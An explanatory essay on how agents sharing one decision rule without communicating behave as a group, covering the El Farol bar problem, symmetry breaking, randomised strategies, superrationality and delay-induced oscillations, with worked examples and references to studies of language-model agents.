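# How agents that share a decision rule but cannot communicate behave as a group

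## What does it mean for agents to share a rule without communicating?

Drivers choosing between two roads and computers choosing between two servers face a similar problem. Each option gets worse as more of them pick it, and each driver or computer has to pick before seeing what the others have done. They could split up if they could talk, but if they can't, and they all reason the same way, they can easily all pick one option and then all move to the other. Economists and physicists have studied such groups for decades, often with a toy problem about a bar. More recently, researchers have given the same problem to AI agents, which are programs built on language models. These agents can be unusually alike because they may all be copies of one model.

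### The bar in Santa Fe

El Farol is a real bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to offer Irish music on Thursday nights. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. They do not talk to each other beforehand, past visits do not change their tastes, and they know only how many people came in earlier weeks. In Arthur's version, the evening is pleasant if "fewer than 60%" of them go. Bell (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment*, and Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, also count an evening with exactly 60 people as pleasant, which makes the bar's capacity 60.

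Suppose 35 people came to the bar last week. One of Arthur's sample forecasting methods predicts 35 again, and another takes the mirror image around 50 and predicts 65. Either guess is defensible for one person. But if all 100 people predict 35, they all go, and if they all predict 65, they all stay home. No shared forecast can come true, because a forecast of 60 or less brings 100 people and a forecast above 60 brings none. Better data would not help, since attendance depends on the forecast itself. The Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem* likens this to the Liar's Paradox, the sentence that is false if it is true.

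The argument depends on the payoffs. Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, considers people who would rather stay home than sit in an empty bar. For them, the shared forecast "nobody will come" is correct every week. He also points out that a forecast can leave people indifferent between the bar and home, in which case any turnout is consistent with it. Böhm concludes that Arthur was wrong to say that no correct forecasting model exists. That seems logically right, but neither forecast helps people who want to hear the music, because the first is accurate when the bar is empty and the second gives no one a reason to go rather than stay home.

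Arthur wrote several dozen forecasting methods and gave each simulated agent a random handful of them (6, 12 or 23, say), so the agents did not share a forecast. Each agent acted on whichever of its methods had lately been most accurate. Attendance went up and down but averaged 60. Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone held the same set of methods. The agents would all score those methods in the same way against the same attendance record, so they would rank the same method first each week (ties aside), and either all of them would go or none would. A larger common set might change which weeks are crowded and which are empty, but it could not produce a week with 60 people. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, a commentary on Arthur's paper, Kets concludes more generally that any steady state in the bar needs lasting differences between the people.

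### What the agents share and what they can see

A *shared rule*, or policy, maps what an agent has observed to what it does, and every agent in the group uses the same one. An example is "go if last week's attendance was below 60". A rule can also set the probability of an action, as in "go with probability 0.6".

Every agent sees the same *public history*, the record of past outcomes such as weekly attendance. Each agent also has a *private history* that it alone remembers, mainly its own past choices and what they earned. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language models play a small version of the bar problem and gave each agent both histories: the attendance in roughly the last five to ten rounds and the results of its own earlier decisions.

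Private history alone does not make identical agents act differently. In the first round nobody has any history, so agents with the same fixed rule make the same choice. They then get the same payoff and remember the same thing, so they choose alike again in the second round, and so on for as long as the game lasts. For their choices to differ, something else has to differ first, such as a random draw, a name, a starting position or a bit of luck that affects one agent and not another. Theorists call the step by which agents that start out identical come to act differently *symmetry breaking*.

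Once agents differ in some way, the same rule can lead them to behave differently. Alpern and Reyniers (2002), in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, study agents who start at random on a set of locations and want to end up with one agent at each. Every agent sees how many agents are at each location, and all follow the same rule. Suppose there are five agents and five locations, with three agents at one location, two at another and the other three locations empty. Alpern and Reyniers have the group of three head for the empty locations, while each agent in the group of two picks at random between the two occupied ones. All five have the same instructions, but they act on different parts of them because each knows where it is standing.

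Agents can share a rule without acting alike. According to Mori and Johnson, agents that all use the same random rule do little harm as long as their draws are independent. They attribute the harm to agents that apply the same deterministic reasoning to the same history. The history then works like a common signal, and the agents crowd together without copying one another, which is called *herding*.

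"No communication" means that agents send each other no messages, either before or during a choice, though they may still observe one another. *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems* distinguishes between players who observe one another's actions, players who receive an aggregate report of those actions, and players who observe only their own payoffs. Arthur's bar belongs to the second case, as does a traffic bulletin that every driver hears but none can answer. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) varied what agents could observe. Their ten identical AI agents saw their own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, for instance that the group's total was too high. The experimenters then added links that let one agent see what another had done in earlier rounds, but still did not let agents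 exchange messages.

### When acting alike helps and when it hurts

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling asked how two people who cannot communicate might still meet. He answered that they can if both think of the same obvious spot and go there. Alpern and Reyniers consider the opposite problem, in which people want to spread out. Some friends in New York expect an old friend to visit but do not know where the visitor will go first, so they want to cover as many likely places as possible. If each of them works out the most likely place and goes there, they cover only that place.

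Schelling's problem is a *coordination game*, in which players do well by choosing the same thing. The reversed story is an *anti-coordination game*, in which they do better by choosing differently. In a *congestion game*, in the sense relevant to the bar, an option becomes less valuable as more players choose it. The last two categories overlap but are not the same. A wide road may get a little slower with each car and still be better than the alternative when every driver is on it. This is a congestion game in which acting alike does no damage. The bar is both a congestion game and an anti-coordination game because it cannot hold everybody. Kets (2007) writes in *The Minority Game* that players in congestion games must "coordinate to differentiate".

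Ilami and Heydari ran six games with one population of agents, varied how many observation links the agents had, and measured how well the group did. In the three games where individually attractive behaviour broadly served the group, such as a game of agreeing on a total, more observation went with better results or made no difference. In the other three, which included El Farol, more observation went with worse results. In the logs, an agent's changes of action followed the earlier actions of the agents it could see, by imitation in five of the games and by avoidance in El Farol, which may explain these results. Even avoidance can fail to prevent crowding at the El Farol bar, because agents that all avoid the same thing at the same moment are still moving together.

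The evidence for this clean split is limited. All the agents ran on one small model, and the statistical test across games gave p = 0.05, the lowest value possible in a one-sided comparison of three games with three others. The direction of the result does match what the theory of the two kinds of game predicts.

### Sixty of a hundred, but which sixty?

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose a night in an uncrowded bar is worth 1, a night at home 0, and a night in an overcrowded bar −1. If exactly 60 people go, each guest gets 1 and would get 0 by staying home, while each person at home gets 0 and would get −1 by becoming the sixty-first guest. No one can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. With fewer than 60 guests, anyone at home could gain by going, and with more than 60, any guest could gain by leaving.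 Leaving aside choices made at random, the equilibria are therefore all the ways of picking 60 people out of 100, as Bell notes. There are about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> of them.

In every 60-person equilibrium, some people go to the bar and others stay home. If all 100 went or all 100 stayed home, any one of them would gain by doing the opposite. Bell also shows that all the 60-person equilibria are efficient, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

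The group has no way to reach one of these equilibria. Swapping one guest with one person at home gives another equally good equilibrium. An agent that knows the whole theory, the capacity and the full attendance record knows that 60 should go, but cannot tell whether it is one of the 60. Kets makes this argument for the minority game, a simpler game related to the bar problem, in which whoever is on the smaller side wins. No equilibrium with fixed roles stands out as better or safer than the others, so players who cannot talk beforehand lack the information needed to put one into practice. The only equilibrium in which all agents follow the same instruction is one in which they all randomise with the same probability.

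### Telling good outcomes from bad ones

In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet, Marsili and Ottino call Arthur's result, an average attendance of 60, trivial under quite general conditions. Simple automata that each go 60% of the time would also average 60, without reading the attendance record. They think the distance from capacity each night is worth measuring instead, because a night with 40 people wastes places and a night with 80 is too crowded to enjoy, yet the two nights average 60.

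Under the payoffs above, groups with the same average attendance can fare very differently. For example, two groups of 100 could both average 50 people a night, one because the same 50 people always go and the other because attendance alternates between zero and 100. A planner with a list of names could instead send the same 60 people every night, or rotate the places so that each person goes on three nights out of five.

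| Pattern | Average attendance | Capacity used | Average payoff per night | Volatility | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 50 every night | 50 | 83% | 0.5 | 0 | 50 people get 1, 50 get 0 |
| Nobody, then everybody | 50 | 0% | −0.5 | 100 | all get −0.5 |
| Planner, same 60 every night | 60 | 100% | 0.6 | 0 | 60 people get 1, 40 get 0 |
| Planner, rotating places | 60 | 100% | 0.6 | 0 | all get 0.6 |

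*Capacity used* here is the share of the 60 comfortable places that someone enjoys, so an overcrowded night counts as zero. Mori and Johnson count overload and unused places separately, which makes sense when the resource is a power supply that overload can break. *Average payoff* depends on the value of a night at home. Bell fixes that value, while Mori and Johnson reward an agent for staying home when the bar is overcrowded and penalise it for staying home when there is room, so their payoffs are not directly comparable with hers.

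*Volatility* measures how much the group's total choice varies over time. Each agent scores +1 for going and −1 for staying, and volatility is the variance of the nightly total divided by the number of agents, N. Moro's *The Minority Game* gives two reference points. Volatility is 1 if every agent flips a fair coin, and 1/N is the lowest value an odd number of agents can reach while the majority alternates between the two sides. In the table, the group that alternates between nobody and everybody has totals of −100 and +100, which give a variance of 10,000 and a volatility of 100. Low volatility doesn't by itself show that the group is using the bar well, because volatility is 0 whenever attendance is constant. It is 0 if the same 50 people go every night and leave ten places empty, and also if the same 100 people overcrowd the bar every night.

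*Fairness* can conflict with all of these measures, since the worst pattern in the table is perfectly equal. Mori and Johnson measure fairness by how much success varies between agents and by the longest run of rounds in which an agent gets nothing. Measuring it matters because groups do not necessarily move towards the planner's rotation. In *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited*, which analyses agents who learn from their own payoffs, the population eventually divides into agents who always go and agents who almost never do.

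Volatility also gives a precise meaning to the worry about agents that think alike. Suppose each of N agents goes on half the nights, and let ρ be the average correlation between the choices of two agents: 1 if they always do the same thing, 0 if their choices are unrelated. Each agent's score then has a variance of 1, and adding up the variances and the correlations gives

volatility = 1 + (N − 1)ρ.

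With 100 agents, this is 1 if their choices are uncorrelated, as with independent coin flips, and 100 if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in any two agents, gives 10.9. The value falls below 1 only if the correlation is negative, so that one agent tends to stay home when another goes. The planner's rotation achieves this by assigning turns to specific agents. Agents that share a rule and a public record can easily end up with positively correlated choices, and the best they can count on from choosing independently at random is zero correlation.

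## How well can identical agents split themselves between options in a single round?

Identical agents who do not randomise cannot reach even zero correlation. Their choices are perfectly correlated and stay that way however long they play.

### Identical agents with a fixed rule never separate

The earlier reasoning about the first two rounds extends to every round by induction. An agent's state is everything it remembers. If the states are identical at the start of round *t*, agents with the same deterministic rule and the same public history act alike and receive the same payoff, so their states are still identical at the start of round *t* + 1. Whatever deterministic rule they share, in every round either all the agents go to the bar and overcrowd it, or they all stay home.

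The proof assumes that an agent's payoff depends only on its choice and how many others made the same choice. A doorman who let in 60 of the 100 arrivals at random would break this assumption. The 60 agents who got in would remember a different outcome from the 40 turned away, so the same rule could lead the two groups to choose differently the next week.

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who in 1980 studied networks of anonymous processors, which have no names and all run the same program. Exactly one of them has to declare itself the leader. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) gives the proof in its chapter *Leader election*. If all the processors in a ring are in the same state, they send and receive the same messages and move to the same new state, so if one declares itself the leader, they all do. Angluin's result is stronger than the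 bar problem requires, because it shows that agents identical in every respect cannot choose a single leader even when they can communicate.

Angluin also showed that anonymous processors can elect a leader if they can make random choices, as *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) recounts. But Aspnes points out that no random method can guarantee a single leader by a fixed deadline, because the processors' random choices might all match until then, and they would behave exactly like deterministic processors. This limit also applies to agents that choose only once, since their deadline is a single round.

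### Two agents that must differ

The smallest version of the problem is the XOR game. Two agents each pick one of two actions, and both get 1 if they pick differently and 0 if they pick the same. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) use this game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to examine *parameter sharing*, in which programmers train a single neural network by trial and error and install it in every agent on a team. Programmers often train teams this way.

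Suppose the shared network picks the first action with probability α. The two agents then pick different actions with probability 2α(1 − α), which is also their expected reward. This is 0 if the network always picks the same action, and its maximum is 0.5, when α is one half. Fu and colleagues prove that two agents with separate networks, which no longer share a decision rule, can learn to score 1, because one can settle on the first action and the other on the second. Which agent takes which action can depend on how the networks were initialised.

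Programmers share networks because it often works better. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares shared and separate networks on ten battle maps from the video game StarCraft. The shared network had the higher median win rate on all ten, by 90.6% to 13.0% on one map and by 100% to 99.1% on the easiest. Units in a battle see different things from where they stand, so one network can give them different orders. Even so, Fu and colleagues improved on a leading method in many StarCraft and simulated football scenarios by using separate networks, or a network that takes the agent's identity into account. How much sharing hurts performance seems to depend on how much the agents' situations already differ, and in the XOR game they are identical.

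Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, found a way to exceed 0.5 while keeping the shared network. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team. When deciding what to do, each agent ignores any teammate whose number is lower than its own. The agent with the highest number ignores everyone else, while the one with the lowest takes the whole team into account. The agents therefore process different information even though they run the same network.

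This method succeeded every time in the XOR game and in a version with three agents and three actions. Agents trained with six other methods succeeded half the time in the two-agent game when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities, and never when each took its most likely action. Patil and colleagues describe these methods as deterministic baselines that plateau near 0.5, but a deterministic shared rule scores 0, and 0.5 is the score for flipping a coin.

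The improvement from 0.5 to 1 required a round of communication. Agents that cannot broadcast their numbers are still limited to 2α(1 − α), however many random numbers they draw. When the experimenters replaced the ranking with noise from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, the scores fell back to 0 and 0.5. The only other method to reach 1 has the agents choose one after another in a fixed order that somebody has to supply.

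Patil and colleagues also prove that if each agent broadcasts a string of *k* random bits, the highest possible probability that *n* agents with *n* actions all choose differently equals the probability that all *n* strings are different. For 100 agents with 20 bits each, this is about 99.5%. However, training five agents to use the strings did not converge, which they attribute partly to scarce rewards. Five agents choosing at random all pick different actions only 3.8% of the time, so they rarely get a success to learn from.

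### Flipping coins at the bar

Without a broadcast, the agents can still randomise separately. Sasidevan and Dhar (2012), in *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game*, repeat Arthur's story about presenting the bar problem at a conference, where the session chair, Paul Krugman, objected that it had a simple and efficient solution in which everyone tosses a coin. How efficient this is depends on the probability that the coin assigns to each option.

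If each of N agents goes with probability *p*, average attendance is N*p* and its standard deviation is √(N*p*(1 − *p*)). With 100 agents and *p* = 0.6, the average is 60 and the standard deviation is √24, or about 4.9, so attendance is usually between 55 and 65. This is close to the ideal of 60, but even one visitor above 60 spoils the evening for everyone.

An agent has a pleasant evening if it goes and at most 59 of the other 99 go too. The expected number of pleasant visits is therefore

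100*p* × P(at most 59 of the other 99 go).

At *p* = 0.6 the second factor is 0.505, which gives 30.3 pleasant visits. Average attendance matches the bar's capacity, but the bar is overcrowded on nearly half of all nights. If everyone goes a little less often, the bar loses some visitors but avoids most of the overcrowded nights. The number of pleasant visits peaks at 49.3, when *p* is about 0.516, whereas a planner could get 60 by choosing which 60 people go.

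The *best common probability* is the value of *p* that gives the group its best expected result when everyone uses it independently. It depends on what counts as a good result. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for a pleasant evening, 0 for staying home and −1 for an overcrowded evening), overcrowding is worse than staying home, and the best common probability drops to about 0.498.

| How the agents choose | Average attendance | Chance of overcrowding | Pleasant visits per night | Average payoff |
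|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each goes with probability 0.498 | 49.8 | 1.6% | 48.8 | 0.48 |
| Each goes with probability 0.516 | 51.6 | 3.6% | 49.3 | 0.47 |
| Each goes with probability 0.6 | 60 | 46% | 30.3 | 0.01 |
| A planner sends 60 people | 60 | 0% | 60 | 0.60 |

Volatility is almost the same in the first three rows. For independent choices it equals 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1.00 at *p* = 0.498 and 0.96 at *p* = 0.6. The row with the lowest volatility still performs worst because of where its attendance is centred.

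Larger groups can do better. Suppose 10,000 people share a bar with room for 6,000. The standard deviation of attendance is about 49, less than 1% of capacity, so the group needs only a small safety margin. The number of pleasant visits is highest when everyone goes with probability of about 0.586, which yields about 97% of the possible visits, compared with 82% in the group of 100. The group still needs the margin, because if everyone goes with probability 0.6, the bar is overcrowded on about half of all nights however large the group is.

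### As many restaurants as customers

Having more agents does not help in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, which *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games* (Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti, 2011) describes as a relative of the bar problem. N customers choose among N restaurants, each of which can serve only one customer a day. The customers agree on which restaurants are better, so if they all follow the rule "go to the best one", only one of them eats.

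Suppose instead that the restaurants are equally good and each customer picks one at random. Each customer misses a particular restaurant with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)<sup>N</sup>, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows. About 37% of the restaurants therefore stand empty. Each of the others serves one person, so about 63% of the customers eat and the rest go hungry.

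Customers who all use the same probabilities fill the most restaurants, on average, when they are equally likely to pick each one. The expected number of restaurants in use is the sum of 1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>N</sup> over all the restaurants, where N is the number of customers and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that a customer picks restaurant *i*. Each term rises more slowly as *p<sub>i</sub>* grows, so the sum increases when some probability moves from a likelier restaurant to a less likely one, until the two are equal.

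Random choice worked well for the large bar because the random variation in attendance was small compared with its 6,000 places. Each restaurant in the Kolkata problem has one place and gets one visitor on average, with a standard deviation of about one, and adding restaurants and customers does not change that. Random choice works well when many agents share a few large options and badly when each option has room for only one or two.

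Whether partial success counts also matters. Feeding 63% of the customers may be acceptable, but the chance that all N customers eat is N!/N<sup>N</sup>, which is 0.04% for ten customers. In the XOR game and its larger versions, the agents get nothing unless they all choose differently.

### What each visitor costs the others

A group that settles on the best common probability may not stick to it, because each member might prefer to do something else. A *symmetric mixed equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent randomises with the same probability. An agent is willing to randomise only if its options are equally good. If an uncrowded bar is worth 1, staying home 0 and a crowded bar −1, the bar is as good as home when there is an even chance that at most 59 of the other 99 agents go, which happens at *p* = 0.601.

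There is only one such probability, because the chance of finding room falls steadily as *p* rises. Bell also shows that agents who all randomise must use the same probability. If one went more often than another, the less frequent visitor would face a slightly larger crowd, since that crowd would include the more frequent one, so the two could not both be indifferent between the bar and home.

It is a coincidence that 0.601 is so close to the bar's capacity of 60%. Bell gets an equilibrium of 0.6 and an efficient probability of about 0.5 from payoffs of 2.02, 1.02 and 0. Subtracting the value of staying home makes these almost the same as 1, 0 and −1. With other payoffs, the equilibrium would be different. It would be about 0.54 if an overcrowded evening were nine times as bad as a pleasant one is good, and about 0.66 if it were only a ninth as bad as a pleasant one is good.

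In equilibrium, everyone's expected payoff is 0, the same as if the bar closed. If they all used the best common probability, each would get 0.48.

The gap arises because each agent considers only its own payoff. If exactly 60 of the others go, one more visitor makes the bar overcrowded and lowers the payoff of each of those 60 from 1 to −1, a total loss of 120. In equilibrium, the chance that exactly 60 of the other 99 go is about 0.081, so an extra visit lowers the others' total payoff by 9.7 on average, while the visitor expects to gain nothing. At *p* = 0.498, that chance is only 0.008, so an extra visit lowers the others' total payoff by 0.96 on average, which equals the visitor's expected gain. Because the two balance, a slightly higher or lower probability would not benefit the group.

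In Kolkata, when the restaurants are equally good, picking at random is both an equilibrium and the best common rule, because a customer who switches restaurants makes one less crowded and adds to an identical crowd at another. At the bar, selfish agents go too often because they ignore that going might spoil the evening for 60 people, while staying home crowds nobody.

### Choosing for all the copies at once

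Suppose the other 99 agents each go with probability 0.498. An agent that does the same has an expected payoff of 0.48, while one that is certain to go has an expected payoff of 0.96. A self-interested agent that takes the others' behaviour as given will therefore go. But if all 100 agents reason this way, they all go and each gets −1.

In a June 1983 essay, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a purer case. A trillionaire named Platonia writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends in a telegram, provided exactly one of them does. The telegram is free, and the thinkers may not contact one another. Anyone who doesn't send a telegram has no chance of winning, so everyone seems to have reason to send one. But if they all do, nobody wins. Everyone sending is the only symmetric equilibrium. If each of them instead sent a telegram with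 probability *p*, the chance of exactly one telegram would be 20*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>19</sup>, which reaches its maximum of 38% at *p* = 1/20.

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argued that truly rational players should take the second view, which he called *superrational*. He wrote that if reasoning alone settles the question, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. Each player should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone reasons the same way, and choose the best of those.

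Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect) once, and that choice applied against all nineteen others. They would get $57 each if everyone cooperated and $19 each if everyone defected. Of the first seven replies he reports, five were defections, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. Sidney Nagel, who defected, made the main objection, which was that his choice could not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed, and then defecting paid more. Hofstadter agreed that nobody's choice influenced anybody else's, but argued that similar minds facing the same problem are likely to reach the same answer anyway.

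Sasidevan and Dhar developed a similar idea into a formal solution, the *co-action equilibrium*, for a repeated minority game with two restaurants. With five agents, three might go to restaurant B one day and lose while two go to A and win. If the two winners stay at A the next day, a loser who moves there alone makes A the crowded one and loses again. The losers therefore have no reason to move, and the same three agents lose every day. Dhar and colleagues had already noticed this problem in their 2011 paper and called it very unfair, but they found no switching probabilities that would remove every agent's incentive to cheat.

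In the co-action equilibrium, agents in the same position recognise that they will all choose the same probability. Suppose the winners stay at A and each loser stays at B with probability *q*. A loser wins if it stays and at least one of the other two losers leaves, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*²). This is highest at *q* = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and gives each loser a 38% chance of winning instead of none.

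A loser might plan to cheat by staying put while the others move. Sasidevan and Dhar reply that this amounts to choosing *q* = 1, and that the other losers, being equally rational, would choose it too, which would put the cheat back in the trap.

This reply applies only to agents in the same position. If the losers used *q* = 0.58, the two winners would win again only 19% of the time by staying, so they have reason to change their behaviour too. Sasidevan and Dhar find that when agents care only about the next day, everyone ends up tossing a fair coin, which gives each agent a 31% chance of winning. Everyone would do better if the winners stayed and each loser moved with probability 0.3, which would give the winners a 34% chance and the losers 36%. But neither side can rely on the other to keep to this plan, because reasoning as one coordinates agents only within each group.

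How convincing the superrational argument is depends on how alike the agents really are. If a designer writes one rule and installs it in every agent, the designer is choosing for all of them, and the best common probability is simply the right choice. Nobody has to believe anything unusual about rationality. Exact copies that decide for themselves from the same information are close to this case. The outcome in which just one of them decides to cheat does not occur, so it makes little sense for an agent to plan around it. (They can still act differently, because the shared decision is to flip a coin and each flips its own.)

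For people, the objection seems much stronger. Hofstadter gave the same letter to friends he considered about equally bright, and their answers still differed. Someone in that position has little reason to think their own choice determines what the others will do.

### When all the agents share one payoff

Agents have no reason to cheat if they all want the same thing. In a *common-payoff game*, every agent receives the same reward, as the two agents in the XOR game do. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that if no small change made by all the agents together would improve their shared rule in such a game, the rule is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no single agent can improve the result by changing its own behaviour, even drastically.

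The proof works by contradiction. Suppose no small change to the shared rule would raise the common payoff, but one agent could raise it by switching alone to some action. If every agent shifts a small probability ε towards that action, the chance that exactly one agent's choice changes is roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, the benefit of the single changes outweighs any harm from the multiple ones. The shift then improves the shared rule, which contradicts the assumption.

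The bar behaves this way if every agent receives the group's average payoff. At *p* = 0.498, an extra visit raises the visitor's payoff by 0.96 and lowers the others' combined payoff by the same amount, so the average does not change. An agent that cares about the average has no reason to go more or less often. With selfish payoffs, the theorem does not apply, and the same agent would go every time. Emmons and colleagues show that the result still holds approximately if the agents' payoffs are nearly equal.

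A Nash equilibrium can still be a poor result. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best shared rule is to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi tosses a coin, the other cannot change that average. Sending one taxi to each group earns 2, but getting there from the coin toss requires changing both taxis. Retraining one agent at a time therefore cannot improve a team that has reached its best shared rule.

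An equilibrium is not always the best shared rule. If each group is large enough to need both taxis, the team earns 1 when the taxis go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Tossing coins is still an equilibrium, but it is the worst shared rule, and both taxis could go home instead.

Sometimes a team should not try to split up. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that receive a reward of 1 if they all choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. If the robots try for the higher reward by randomising, each choosing *b* with probability 1/10, they succeed only 39% of the time, so the best shared rule is for all of them to choose *a*.

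Under the theorem, no single agent can improve on a locally best shared rule by changing its own behaviour, but several agents changing at once might. Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from some special cases, if a locally best shared rule involves randomising, some combination of small changes by several agents would improve the result. In randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best shared rule they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the size of the game. The share could be quite different in practical problems, which are not drawn at random.

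The taxis show that a shared random rule can be unstable. If one taxi starts to favour the trip home even slightly, the other does better by always going to work, and then the first does better by always going home. This instability is a weakness for a team that wants to keep its shared rule, but it lets agents that can change separately reach the better outcome. The separately trained networks in the XOR game come to choose different actions this way. Agents that share one fixed rule and act only once cannot diverge like this, though they may be able to if they play repeatedly and remember what happened to them.

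## Why do groups that follow one rule swing back and forth?

Suppose the 100 people in Santa Fe all follow the rule "go if last week was not crowded". If 44 people came last week, all 100 go this week and overcrowd the bar. Next week they all stay home. Because the bar was empty, they all go again the week after that. Attendance alternates between 100 and zero for as long as they keep to the rule.

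If the attendance figures arrive a week late, the swings get longer. After two quiet weeks, everyone goes two weeks in a row, because news of the first crowded night doesn't reach them until after the second. Then they all stay home for two weeks.

Drivers can also swing back and forth between two roads. *r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control* (Mareček, Shorten and Yu, 2018) describes two similar roads into a city centre and a traffic authority that announces a travel time of 10 minutes for one and 20 for the other. If all drivers respond by taking the road with the lower time, it becomes the slower one, and the congestion then alternates between the two roads. Under simple assumptions, this can happen however the authority calculates the times, as long as it announces a single time for each road and the two times differ.

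### Correcting part of the imbalance

Most groups respond less violently than this. To see how strong a response has to be before a group starts to swing, let *e*<sub>t</sub> be the imbalance in round *t*: the number of agents at an option minus the number that would balance the options. Suppose that in each round the group as a whole corrects a fraction *g* of the imbalance it last saw. This fraction is the *gain*. If the agents see the latest figures, then

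*e*<sub>t+1</sub> = *e*<sub>t</sub> − *g* *e*<sub>t</sub> = (1 − *g*) *e*<sub>t</sub>.

Each round multiplies the imbalance by 1 − *g*, so it dies away if 1 − *g* is between −1 and 1, that is, if the gain *g* is between 0 and 2. With a gain below 1, the group approaches balance from one side. With a gain between 1 and 2, it overshoots every time, but by less and less. At 2, it swings between two equal and opposite imbalances forever, and above 2, the swings grow until every agent is on the same side.

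The gain depends on the size of the group as well as on the rule. Suppose each driver on the busier road has a 1% chance of switching for every surplus car. With 100 drivers on that road, an average of one switches per surplus car, so the gain is 1. With 300 drivers, an average of three switch, so the gain is 3. A cautious rule that works in a small town could therefore make traffic in a city swing back and forth.

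The all-or-nothing rule at the bar turns a small difference in attendance near capacity into a very large difference the next week. If 61 people came last week, which is one too many, all 61 stay away this week.

### What late figures do

If the figures are *d* rounds older, the agents correct an imbalance that may no longer exist:

*e*<sub>t+1</sub> = *e*<sub>t</sub> − *g* *e*<sub>t−d</sub>.

The table shows 100 drivers choosing between two equally good roads, starting with 82 on road A. In the rows with older figures, 82 drivers also took road A in the round before the start. The number on road A cannot go below 0 or above 100.

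| Figures | Gain | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.5 | 82 | 66 | 58 | 54 | 52 | 51 |
| Latest | 1.5 | 82 | 34 | 58 | 46 | 52 | 49 |
| Latest | 2.5 | 82 | 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One round older | 0.5 | 82 | 66 | 50 | 42 | 42 | 46 |
| One round older | 1.5 | 82 | 34 | 0 | 24 | 99 | 100 |

With a gain of 0.5 and older figures, the drivers split evenly in round 2, but the figures they see still show 66 cars on road A, so eight more drivers leave it. The group eventually settles. With a gain of 1.5, the group settles if drivers see the latest figures, but swings from one extreme to the other if the figures are a round older.

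For *d* = 1, if the imbalance changes by the same factor λ every round, the equation becomes λ² − λ + *g* = 0. When *g* is above ¼, the two solutions are complex numbers, so the imbalance swings back and forth. Each solution has size √*g* because their product is *g*, so the swings shrink only if *g* is below the limit of 1. When *g* is ¼ or less, the group settles without overshooting.

For any delay, the group settles if and only if

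0 < *g* < 2 cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)).

Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x<sub>n+1</sub> − x<sub>n</sub> + Ax<sub>n−k</sub> = 0*, credits this result to Kuruklis and to Simon Levin and Robert May, who studied such equations in *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976). The limit on the gain is 2 for the latest figures, 1 for figures one round older, about 0.62 for two rounds and about 0.15 for ten. Doubling a long delay roughly halves this limit. At the limit, the group moves in a steady wave that repeats every 4*d* + 2 rounds, so older figures also make the swings slower.

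The formula is exact only when the correction is proportional to the imbalance. In other groups, it describes what happens close to balance.

### Agents that reconsider at different times

In these examples, everyone moves at once. Having agents reconsider at different moments would stop the swings only if the later agents could see what the early ones did. Otherwise, the later agents may react to congestion that the early movers have already relieved.

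In 1988, Huberman and Hogg described "computational ecologies", in which large numbers of programs on a network compete for resources such as processors, using imperfect and outdated information. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), Kephart and colleagues showed a year later that simulations agreed with the equation that Huberman and Hogg had proposed. Youssefmir and Huberman (1995), in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out the model for two resources. Each agent reconsiders at random moments, at an average rate α, and picks the resource that looks better to it. Its view of each payoff contains a random error with standard deviation σ. If *f* is the fraction of agents using the first resource and ρ is the probability that an agent prefers it, then

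d*f*/d*t* = −α(*f* − ρ).

The probability ρ depends on *f* because crowding changes the payoffs. If information takes time τ to arrive, ρ at time *t* depends on *f* at time *t* − τ.

When the agents have accurate and current information, they reach a Nash equilibrium in which both resources give the same payoff. Larger errors in their information move the group away from that equilibrium towards an even split between the resources. Long delays in the information make the group oscillate, sometimes chaotically, meaning the swings follow no repeating pattern even though nothing in the equation is random.

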